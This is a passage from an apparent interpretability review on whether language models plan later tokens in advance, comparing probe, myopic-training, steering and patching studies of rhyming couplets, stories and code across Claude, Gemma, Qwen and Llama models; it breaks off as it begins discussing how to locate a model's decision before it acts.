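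Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, criticise probes because a powerful one may compute the answer itself. They instead compress all of a prompt's states below the top layer into one code from a fixed list, and do the same for the top-layer state at each later position. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information,

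$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero when one code says nothing about the other. In small models trained on an artificial grammar, the mutual information at ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its initial value. In models trained to find a path through a graph, it stayed high along the path. On short paths it was even higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, which may reflect working backwards from the goal.

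Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. On short paths that the model solved, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model hadn't taken as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. Training models to predict several tokens at once had no consistent effect on these results.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these figures only for comparisons, not as a measure of planning. That seems right. If a model always writes its most likely token, the prompt determines the entire continuation, so the uncompressed states contain complete information about every later token. A decline in the figures with distance then depends on what the compression kept.

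### When the future is predictable anyway

Suppose a model is continuing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 (ignoring the commas). At "6" it has to predict "8", so the state there must represent 8 in some form. A linear probe trained to predict the token three places after the "8" can learn to output "14" whenever it finds that representation. The probe will be right every time, although the model has computed nothing about 14. A probe can be trained to do this for a token at any distance.

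More generally, if the model needs some quantity $u$ for its next prediction and a later token is a function $g(u)$, a probe may be able to predict that token by learning $g$. Its accuracy then depends on how predictable the text is and how complicated a function the probe can learn. An intervention would show whether the model uses this information to predict the later token. Erasing 8 from the state at "6" would disrupt the next prediction, but with the text held fixed, the model would still write "14" after "12", because it needs only "12".

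The same effect occurs more weakly in ordinary text. Features for Mayan architecture that help predict the first word of a paragraph on the subject also carry a lot of information about its last sentence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) therefore distinguishes between whether later events in a story can be decoded from a state and whether steering that state changes which events occur.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the training gradient

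In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine describe two ways a state could come to hold information that later positions use. Under *pre-caching*, training leads the model to compute something at a position because later positions will benefit, even though it is irrelevant to predicting the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones that later positions can use, so the model prepares for later tokens without extra computation.

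Which of these occurs depends on the training signal. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, meaning how badly the model predicted the token after it, and let $\theta$ be the model's weights. The model uses the same weights at every position, but we can imagine giving each position $i$ its own copy $\theta_i$, working out the gradient for each copy and adding them up:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j=i}^{n}\ \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\,\Big|_{\theta_1=\dots=\theta_n=\theta}.$$

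The terms with $j=i$ credit a position for its own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ credit it for later predictions, which encourages pre-caching. A sequence of 64 tokens has 64 terms with $j=i$ and 2,016 with $j>i$. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same division and points out that both signals pass through the same hidden state, so the same numbers have to serve both the current prediction and later ones.

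*Myopic training* drops every term with $j>i$. Attention still reads earlier positions in the usual way, but the backward pass treats their states as fixed, so no position gets credit for being useful later. Formally, the resulting weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

In a myopic model, the weights used at each position minimize that position's own loss, given what earlier positions provide. Anything in such a model that is useful to later positions is a breadcrumb. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts that this gap is small.

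### A task that needs pre-caching, and language

Wu, Morris and Levine first built a task where pre-caching should be unavoidable. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0,\\[2pt] \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n=1.\end{cases}$$

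The value $\sin(10x_n)$ never helps at position $n$ itself. But if the first layer of a two-layer transformer computes it there, the second layer only has to add up the ten previous values. Otherwise, the second layer would have to fetch ten raw numbers and compute a complicated function of all of them at once.

| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
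| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These losses are divided by $p$, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. The myopic models barely improved on that. The ordinary models succeeded even at $p=0.01$, where there is a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine value. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer. This is good evidence that the model computed the value, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship, so a linear probe couldn't have computed the sine from $x_n$ on its own.

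Wu, Morris and Levine got a different result on language when they trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that couldn't read earlier positions. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction from breadcrumbs alone. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there are few earlier positions to read, but fell behind as the text went on.

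A small gap shows that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model may still pre-cache. To test this, a second model was trained purely for next-token prediction while receiving the ordinary model's past states. If the ordinary model were sacrificing much of its current accuracy to help later positions, the second model should have been clearly better. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. This is stronger evidence that pre-caching sacrifices little accuracy than that little pre-caching occurs, since a model with spare capacity could store information for later with almost no effect on its current prediction.

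They then compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. However, training from scratch was too expensive, so they started every model from a published checkpoint produced by ordinary training and trained it on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The gap might have grown partly because larger models need longer to adjust after losing part of their training signal. Sequences of 64 tokens also leave out any preparation over longer distances.

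### Information that arrives through shared weights

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, shared weights can also explain why an early position holds information about later tokens. Suppose a feature for the topic helps a model predict nouns. The model uses the same weights at every position, including those where the next token is obviously a comma, so the feature may appear there even though it doesn't help predict the comma or any later token.

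Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing and separate it from the other two sources. They choose one state, $h_i^k$, at position $i$ after layer $k$. Let $\ell_j^{\text{stop}}$ be the loss at $j$ when the backward pass treats that state as a constant. The gradient then splits into

$$\underbrace{\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_i^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{direct}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla\ell_j-\nabla\ell_j^{\text{stop}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_j\nabla\ell_j^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{shared}} .$$

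The direct part of the gradient runs from the next token's loss through the chosen state to the weights. The pre-cached part also passes through that state, but starts from the losses on later tokens. The shared part bypasses the state. Myopic training removes the pre-cached part and keeps the shared part.

Two toy tasks show when the pre-cached part is needed. In both, the model is given ten random tokens and must continue with ten that follow a rule. If the rule is to repeat whichever token was most common, one layer of attention can count them, and myopic models solved the task. If the rule is to repeat whichever token most often came after "A", the model first has to mark each position whose predecessor was "A" and then attend to the marked positions. The mark doesn't help predict the random tokens. On this task, accuracy on the first rule-governed token was 0.99 with ordinary training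 and 0.76 with myopic training.

To find out which part of the gradient produced a given feature, Rofin and colleagues train each model and then fit linear probes for the features of interest. They then repeat the training exactly, with the same starting weights and data order. At every step of this second run, they measure how far each part of the update moves the probe's reading towards its value in the finished model, and add up these contributions over the run.

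They applied this to a six-layer transformer trained on lists of moves in random games of Othello. Earlier research had found that such models represent the state of the board, although the training data contain only moves. On any turn, some discs could change colour without affecting which moves are legal. These discs are useless for predicting the next move, but they may matter later. The table gives 95% intervals for the contributions, whose units have no independent meaning.

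| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model still learns to represent these squares, but probes read them less accurately. Pre-caching clearly contributes, but its interval's midpoint is 1.8, compared with 6.4 for shared weights. Most of the model's information about these squares seems to come from learning to track squares that did matter on other turns. These figures come from a single training run on 16 central squares, so the exact proportions may not be reliable.

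### A larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, even though these models have only four layers, so model size can't be the only thing that affects the gap.

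One possible reason is that the two groups blocked different gradients. Wu, Morris and Levine let the later loss train the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and block only the gradient into the earlier state. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values, which would also prevent later losses from training these matrices on earlier positions. A model trained that way might learn to read earlier positions poorly even when they contain all the information it needs. Part of the 0.76 could therefore come from poorer reading rather than a lack of pre-cached information. The data, model sizes and amount of training also differ, and nobody seems to have compared the two versions directly.

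Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as accurate in the myopic models, which lack pre-caching, as in the ordinary ones. Direct influence on these features was larger than pre-cached influence in every layer. But for the feature that measures how far into the original story a token came, pre-cached influence was larger in the middle two layers, presumably because this information helps later predictions more than it helps predict the next word.

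### The ratio Q

Training a large model twice to trace its features is too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues use an estimate that needs only the finished model. They remove one sparse-autoencoder feature from the residual stream at position $i$ and keep the text fixed. Let $d_j$ be the KL divergence between the model's predictions for token $j$ with and without the feature. Then

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}} .$$

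If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and all later ones by 0.1 in total, $Q$ is 0.5. Because the text doesn't change, the later effects can only pass through attention. Rofin and colleagues show that $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence if the change is small and the model fits its data well. The approximation holds only near the finished model, so $Q$ can't show how a feature arose earlier in training. $Q$ also leaves out shared weights.

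They calculated $Q$ for 14,565 features in layer 15, using up to ten tokens after each feature's strongest activation. A feature for the article "An" had a $Q$ of 0.011, which fits a feature that matters only for the next word. The highest value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in computer code. Features for code, mathematics and text structure were common at both extremes. A class definition affects how the code should continue many lines later, so it makes sense for a model to store information about it. Values in the thousands also require an extremely small effect on the next token, which is often almost certain in code. Since $Q$ is an average over several texts, one text with a tiny denominator could account for much of a high value.

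Rofin and colleagues then tested whether features with a high $Q$ are the ones that make later tokens decodable. They trained linear maps from the state to tokens up to five places beyond the next one, much as Pal and colleagues had. They measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions that the map relies on most. If pre-caching were the main source of readable future tokens, features with a high $Q$ should have aligned best. Instead, $Q$ and alignment were negatively correlated at every distance, so the features most useful for predicting later tokens tended to be those that mainly affect the next token.

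They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what linear probes usually pick up in general text, but weaker evidence that planning is absent, because a map trained on average text would probably give little weight to a feature that matters only in rhyming poems. Even if such a feature had a very high $Q$, it would hardly affect a correlation over 14,565 features.

### Why both results can hold

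Some models do much worse without credit from later positions, even though the features that predict later tokens mostly help predict the next one. The sine task shows how both can be true. When $p=1$, the correct output is always the sum of the ten previous sines, and a model without pre-caching does no better than one that always outputs zero.

Now suppose that we probe position $n$ for the next output, $y_{n+1}$. The pre-cached value there, $\sin(10x_n)$, is one of ten independent terms in $y_{n+1}$ and explains 10% of its variance. The current answer, $y_n$, shares nine of its ten terms with $y_{n+1}$. Their correlation is 0.9, so $y_n$ explains 81%. At a distance of $k$ positions, the current answer explains

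$$\left(\frac{10-k}{10}\right)^{2}$$

of the variance, which is more than the pre-cached value explains for distances up to six. A probe would therefore rely mainly on the current answer. But the model computes that answer in its top layer, where no later position can read it. The best predictor of the future has no influence on the future at all, while the value on which the whole solution depends is a poor predictor.

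The same probably happens in language. What a position stores for later use need not resemble a later token. It may be a mark that the previous token was "A", the start of a class definition or the distance from the beginning of a story. A probe for future tokens could easily miss all of these. Conversely, what it does find is often a by-product of the current prediction. (That prediction may itself depend on values that still earlier positions stored, so myopic training could make later tokens harder to decode even when the features a probe reads aren't pre-cached.)

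In the couplet, "rabbit" at the line break would be a better candidate for pre-caching than most decodable tokens, because it does little to help predict the next token, "His". But shared weights could also produce it there. The weights that combine a sound and a topic into a rhyming word at "starving" also run at the line break, where attention can supply the same sound and topic. "Rabbit" could then be decodable at the line break even if no later position uses it.

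## Tests of whether models choose a later word in advance

To find out whether a model uses "rabbit" at the line break, researchers have to change the representation there and see what the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that the model plans its rhymes. Later studies of open models differ on whether such planning is universal, rare or limited to a few models. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers changed different things at different positions.

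### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph led back to the line break, although they had expected to find improvisation. Features on "it" fed features for the rhyme sound, which fed features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features at "starving".

When the researchers suppressed or injected such features at the line break in the original model, the probabilities of the last word changed as the graph predicted. To check whether the position mattered, they then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere would have removed little. Injecting "green" elsewhere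 also had no effect, which is more informative.

A second graph, for the word "like", linked the "rabbit" features to features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line that suited the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a change in the required rhyme can't explain this result. The model seems to have picked a particular word in advance and chosen "like a" because of it.

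In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model's line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line that was about books and ended in "delight", the model wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The line ends in the injected word instead of a rhyme for "delight", and the earlier words fit that ending.

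Other lines are less convincing evidence that the model chose the last word in advance. In a couplet about a bot named Claude, the new line was "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to set up "green". One line from the "rabbit" injections ended in "timid hare", so the feature evidently represents the animal as well as the word. Injecting it might just make the model write about rabbits, although that wouldn't explain why the word so often came last. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the earlier words fit the injected one.

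"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half the poems examined. Either the transcoder lacks features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. The researchers also chose the carrot couplet because their method worked on it, and they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

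### Steering 23 open models

Training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive, and nobody outside Anthropic can run these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues therefore used a simpler intervention on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". For each of 20 pairs of families, they computed a steering vector from the average states at one layer and one position:

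$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar h_{\text{old rhyme}}\big).$$

They added $v$ to the residual stream only at that position (either the last word of the first line or the line break after it) and sampled the second line 1,000 times. A sample counted as a success if it ended in any word from the new family.

Steering the last word worked in every model. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The rate was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

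To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines of couplets, removed the last word, and had the model supply it without seeing the first line. For example, the model might receive "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer shows that the line is part of a couplet, so if the model still tends to write "trick", the line itself must lead towards that rhyme. In every model, the original rhyme family came back more often than chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme family at about the same rate.

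Steering can also change a line from its second word. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, the most likely token after the opening word "Now" changed from "it" to "all". They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

Rhyme families differ in meaning as well as sound, which is a problem for the gap test. A line that follows one about a boat will probably mention water, which makes "float" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. Steering keeps the first line the same, but an average over words like "night", "light" and "bright" still contains something about light. Steered towards "-ight", Gemma 2 9B finished the line "Soaring above" with "bathed in a golden light". The model could have been preparing for a rhyme, or it could have been writing a line about light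 that ended in an obvious word. A useful control would steer between words that rhyme but differ in meaning and measure how much the rest of the line changes.

Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Consistent with this, a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after such a word, but not on the line break after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't specifically active on line breaks, and steering at the line break doesn't work in Llama models.

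Maar and colleagues also traced how the information reaches the second line in Gemma 2 9B. In four couplets, they examined the point where steering changes the wording, such as the choice between "every trick" and "sun and rain" after "enduring". Replacing the outputs of two attention heads there with their steered values reproduced 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the choice. Both heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the line. In these examples, the rhyme affects words before the rhyming word, though perhaps only the last few.

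Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme well when they blocked attention to only one of the two positions, but not when they blocked both. Its lines led up to the rhyme best when it could attend to both.

### Planning the answer to a question

The same method can test whether a model plans an answer. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". At the end of a question, they steered the model from one noun towards the other. In all 23 models this changed the share of answers containing the new noun, and it also changed the choice between "a" and "an". On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the new noun appeared at only a fraction of its usual frequency after steering.

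Because each pair contains one "a" noun and one "an" noun, the vector might partly encode the article. After "an", the model is more likely to produce "elephant" than "whale", so changing the article could change the noun even if the model had not chosen the noun in advance.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B tested whether steering changes a later number only by changing the verb before it. The model completes "Now there" after a question such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering towards the answer "1" changed "3" to "1" in only 9% of cases overall, but in the keys example it produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" in the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore can't have changed the number, and the steered state must have influenced both words. This control is necessary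 because the verb alone can affect the number in other models. Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models tend to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is".

### Qwen-3 finds the rhyme but hardly prepares for it

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets than Maar and colleagues did. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time when they also counted pairs that share only a vowel, like "craze" and "page".

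The attribution graphs suggest that the larger models begin the second line with little planning. Later in the line, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picks up features for the rhyme sound. Interventions supported this account. Boosting the near-the-end features early in the second line made models above 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens sooner. Strongly suppressing them lowered these models' rhyming accuracy below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

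To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and injected those from a different couplet at seven times their usual strength. The largest models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

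Steering can change a line without making it lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete each one while they continued to steer it. If the steered lines prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, with a slight trend in favor of the steered lines in the larger models. Success rates were well below 100%, so a better-prepared line could have raised them.

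This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3. Part of the explanation may be that their test detects any tendency above chance, including one that comes from the topic, while Hanna and Ameisen look for a difference when the context already strongly favours a rhyme. The interventions also differ. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering changed less of the relevant information than steering with an average difference between whole states does. Both results are compatible with a slight tendency towards the rhyme in the second line, but they don't support much planning across a whole line in these models.

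Some couplets did show planning over a few words. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a "say night" feature could be active before the model wrote "in the night", where the rhyme word needs "in the" before it. To test whether such features cause the model to prepare for a word, Hanna and Ameisen boosted them while the models continued simple children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night", and boosting "dream" features produced phrases like "had a recurring dream". They required each continuation to contain the boosted feature's word, stay coherent up to that point, and adapt the preceding words to it. Even in the largest model, at most 10% of continuations met all three requirements. Boosting a feature too strongly often made the model write the word where it didn't fit.

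### Readable in three families, used in one model

Ma and Rui compared probes with patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the model under study write a new second line for each, and trained linear probes to predict that line's rhyming word from the states at each position. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and at that distance their probes could predict almost nothing in general text.

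In the largest model of each family, probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did much better than probes at positions in the second line. The difference in accuracy between the line break and the next position tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judged by probe accuracy alone, all three of the largest models would seem to plan at the line break.

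For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a change in topic is a less likely explanation than in the steering experiments. Each prompt also included the opening words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they". Ma and Rui replaced the state at one position with the state from the other prompt, sampled 20 completions per pair, and counted those that ended in the other rhyme.

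The table shows the rates when they replaced the states in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The smaller models not shown here had rates of at most 7% at the line break. Replacing the states at any of the supplied words in the second line had no effect in any model.

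Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows where in its 62 layers the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. In early layers, patching the last word usually changes the rhyme. Around layer 30, this effect drops sharply while the effect of patching the line break rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33. After that, the model seems to rely mainly on the copy at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no such shift. They continue to depend on the last word, even though probes can decode the rhyme at the line break.

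The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five prompt pairs. The 95% interval for the peak is 48 to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%. The evidence for the handoff itself is stronger, because it also appeared when Ma and Rui used steering vectors averaged over 100 prompts per rhyme, with success rates of 85 to 95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40. Maar and colleagues had already found that steering the line break works in this model but not in the Qwen or Llama models.

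Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads responsible. They ranked heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three heads had 95 to 99% of their attention on that word, but patching all three had almost no effect. Adding the next two raised the rate to 46%. Path patching, which isolated the route from the last word through these five heads to the line break, gave 57%, or about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. With 15 heads the rate fell to 32%. Patching randomly chosen heads, heads chosen for attending to the comma, or selected MLP layers at the line break had no effect. Ma and Rui found the best number of heads on the same five pairs, so the 90% is probably a little too high.

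These experiments show that Gemma-3-27B can get the required rhyme from the line break. Ma and Rui scored only the last word, so the experiments don't test whether the rhyme affects the words before it. They also raise the possibility that the state at the line break has an influence only when someone inserts a conflicting state. Maar and colleagues partly address this possibility, since they found that the model prepared for rhymes less well when it couldn't attend to the line break.

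Hanna and Ameisen also found, outside poetry, that information a probe can decode may have little effect on what a model writes. They repeated an experiment in which Dong and colleagues used probes at the end of a prompt to predict which animal a model would add to a story. Their probes worked about as well on Llama-3 8B as the original ones had. But when they replaced the states at the last prompt token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to another animal, the model wrote that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. In most cases it kept the original animal. This shows that the state at that position usually doesn't determine the choice, but not that the model ignores the information there, because it might have worked out the animal again from the rest of the prompt.

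### Couplets and code in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma 2 2B by suppressing sparse-autoencoder features whose decoder vectors strongly promote a word the model writes later. They count a feature as a planning feature only if suppressing it removes that word and also changes the words before it.

The instruction-tuned model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the criteria at any point in the line. Features for "habit" had a causal effect only immediately before the model wrote it, when they combined sounds such as "et" with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". This is good evidence that the model hadn't chosen "habit" in advance. It doesn't rule out that the model stored the required sound somewhere, because only features for a particular later word can meet the criteria.

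Jacopin initially reported a planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which seemed to contradict this. That site was the last prompt token, and the line break has no effect in these models. Jacopin will publish the follow-up experiments separately.

In the original sweeps, the injected word was most probable at the last prompt token for 95 of 136 prompt-word combinations (70%) in Gemma 2 2B. But its probability there exceeded 0.1 in only nine of the 136 combinations and stayed below one in a million in 98. This 70% is not comparable to the 70% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is the rate at which that model wrote the injected word at the end of the line.

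Jacopin also reports that six methods other than suppressing and injecting transcoder features together, including steering vectors and activation patching, never made the chosen rhyming word the model's top prediction. Jacopin originally concluded that only transcoders can reveal planning, but the corrected version limits the claim to the six methods tested. Steering vectors do change the rhyme in all the models that Maar and colleagues tested, so the failure probably has more to do with how Jacopin applied them than with the method itself. Jacopin required one particular word rather than any word with the right sound, and intervened at the last prompt token rather than at the end of the first line.

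Nainani and colleagues found a different result for programming than for poetry. They examined 60 basic Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves and could label its strategy in 24, of which it planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The other 36 were ambiguous, for example because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppression produced nonsense.

In one task, the model has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Before it writes "digits", the first word of the solution, features for "sort" are already active. Suppressing them makes it begin with "max_num" instead, and it never sorts the list. In another task, the model sorts pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features for "1" are active at the token "sorted", and suppressing them makes the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting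 rule.

A third example is less convincing. The model computes a tetrahedral number with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues trace its plan to write "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find". If the task is to "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the causal mask prevents information about tetrahedral numbers from reaching "find", which comes earlier. Suppressing the feature makes the model switch to an incorrect recursive solution, but this may be because it disturbs something more general. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features they labelled as planning also promote many unrelated tokens.

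The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and a competing "-", and it produced the correct formula once the researchers suppressed "-". They infer that instruction tuning helps a model select the right plan rather than teaching it to plan. The sample is small, and the instruction-tuned model's perfect score results from how the researchers chose the tasks.

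### A required rhyme or a chosen word

Steering the last word of the first line is weak evidence for planning, because changing that line's sound would change the rhyme even in a model that only improvises. Steering works best in early layers, where the state still mostly represents the word itself, so it is close to editing the prompt. All the models that Maar and colleagues call planners pass this test, but their case for universal planning depends on the words before the rhyme, where the gap test can't fully distinguish preparation for the rhyme from the influence of the topic.

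An effect at the line break is more informative because it shows that the model has moved information there and uses it. But that information could be only the required sound. For example, Gemma-3-27B might copy "rhymes with fright" to the line break and choose between "night" and "light" seven words later. The line break would then meet Ma and Rui's definition of a planning site even though the model had not chosen the rhyming word in advance.

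The table compares the studies on the two conditions for planning, forward and backward.

| Study | Models | What changed, and where | What counted as success | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, couplets | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | Line ends in the chosen word | Yes, in 70% of cases | Yes in the carrot couplet; no overall rate |
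| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average state at the last word or line break | Any word with the new rhyme | For the rhyme; at the line break clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Some evidence, though topic may contribute |
| Maar and colleagues, questions | The same 23; Gemma 3 27B for is/are | Average state at the end of the question | New noun or number | Partly | Articles change in all; verb and number on some prompts |
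| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | New rhyme | For the rhyme, in the larger models | Little evidence |
| Hanna and Ameisen, stories | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for a particular word | Word appears in a coherent, adapted phrase | Often | At most 10% of outputs meet all requirements |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Word features at earlier positions | Later word disappears and earlier ones change | Not in the couplet; in 13 of 24 labelled code tasks | The same |
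| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Whole state at the last word or line break | Any word with the new rhyme | For the rhyme; at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Word features at each prompt position | Probability of the chosen word as the next token | No, because the word comes next | Not tested |

The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets both conditions for a particular word, and its "habit" result shows that more than the required rhyme changed. The keys question in Gemma 3 27B also meets them, but over a much shorter distance. A small share of the steered stories in Qwen-3 meet them too, although the experimenters supplied the plan. The code tasks meet both conditions under Nainani and colleagues' definition, which requires the intermediate words to change but does not require them to prepare for the later word.

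Model size explains only part of this pattern. Within the Gemma-3 family, the line break starts to matter between 12 and 27 billion parameters, but it already matters in the older Gemma 2 9B and still doesn't in Llama-3.1-70B. A model that always attends back to the last word may rhyme just as well, so training might not favor storing the rhyme anywhere else.

Maar and colleagues tried to change the word while keeping the rhyme the same, much as Lindsey and colleagues had with "rabbit" and "habit". They built a steering vector from a few first lines that almost always led to "night" and a few that almost always led to "light", and added it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhymes. They suggest that choosing a specific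 word in advance may emerge only in larger models. The results from Claude 3.5 Haiku can't be used to test this, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's size.

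## Locating a decision before the model acts on it

Language models also call search tools, send emails and steer vehicles. Such an action is a string of generated tokens, so researchers can ask the same thing about it as about "rabbit": at which position did the model settle on it? "Intention" is a convenient word for what they are looking for, as long as it has a testable meaning. Here, a state counts as an intention if it comes before the action and meets three conditions:

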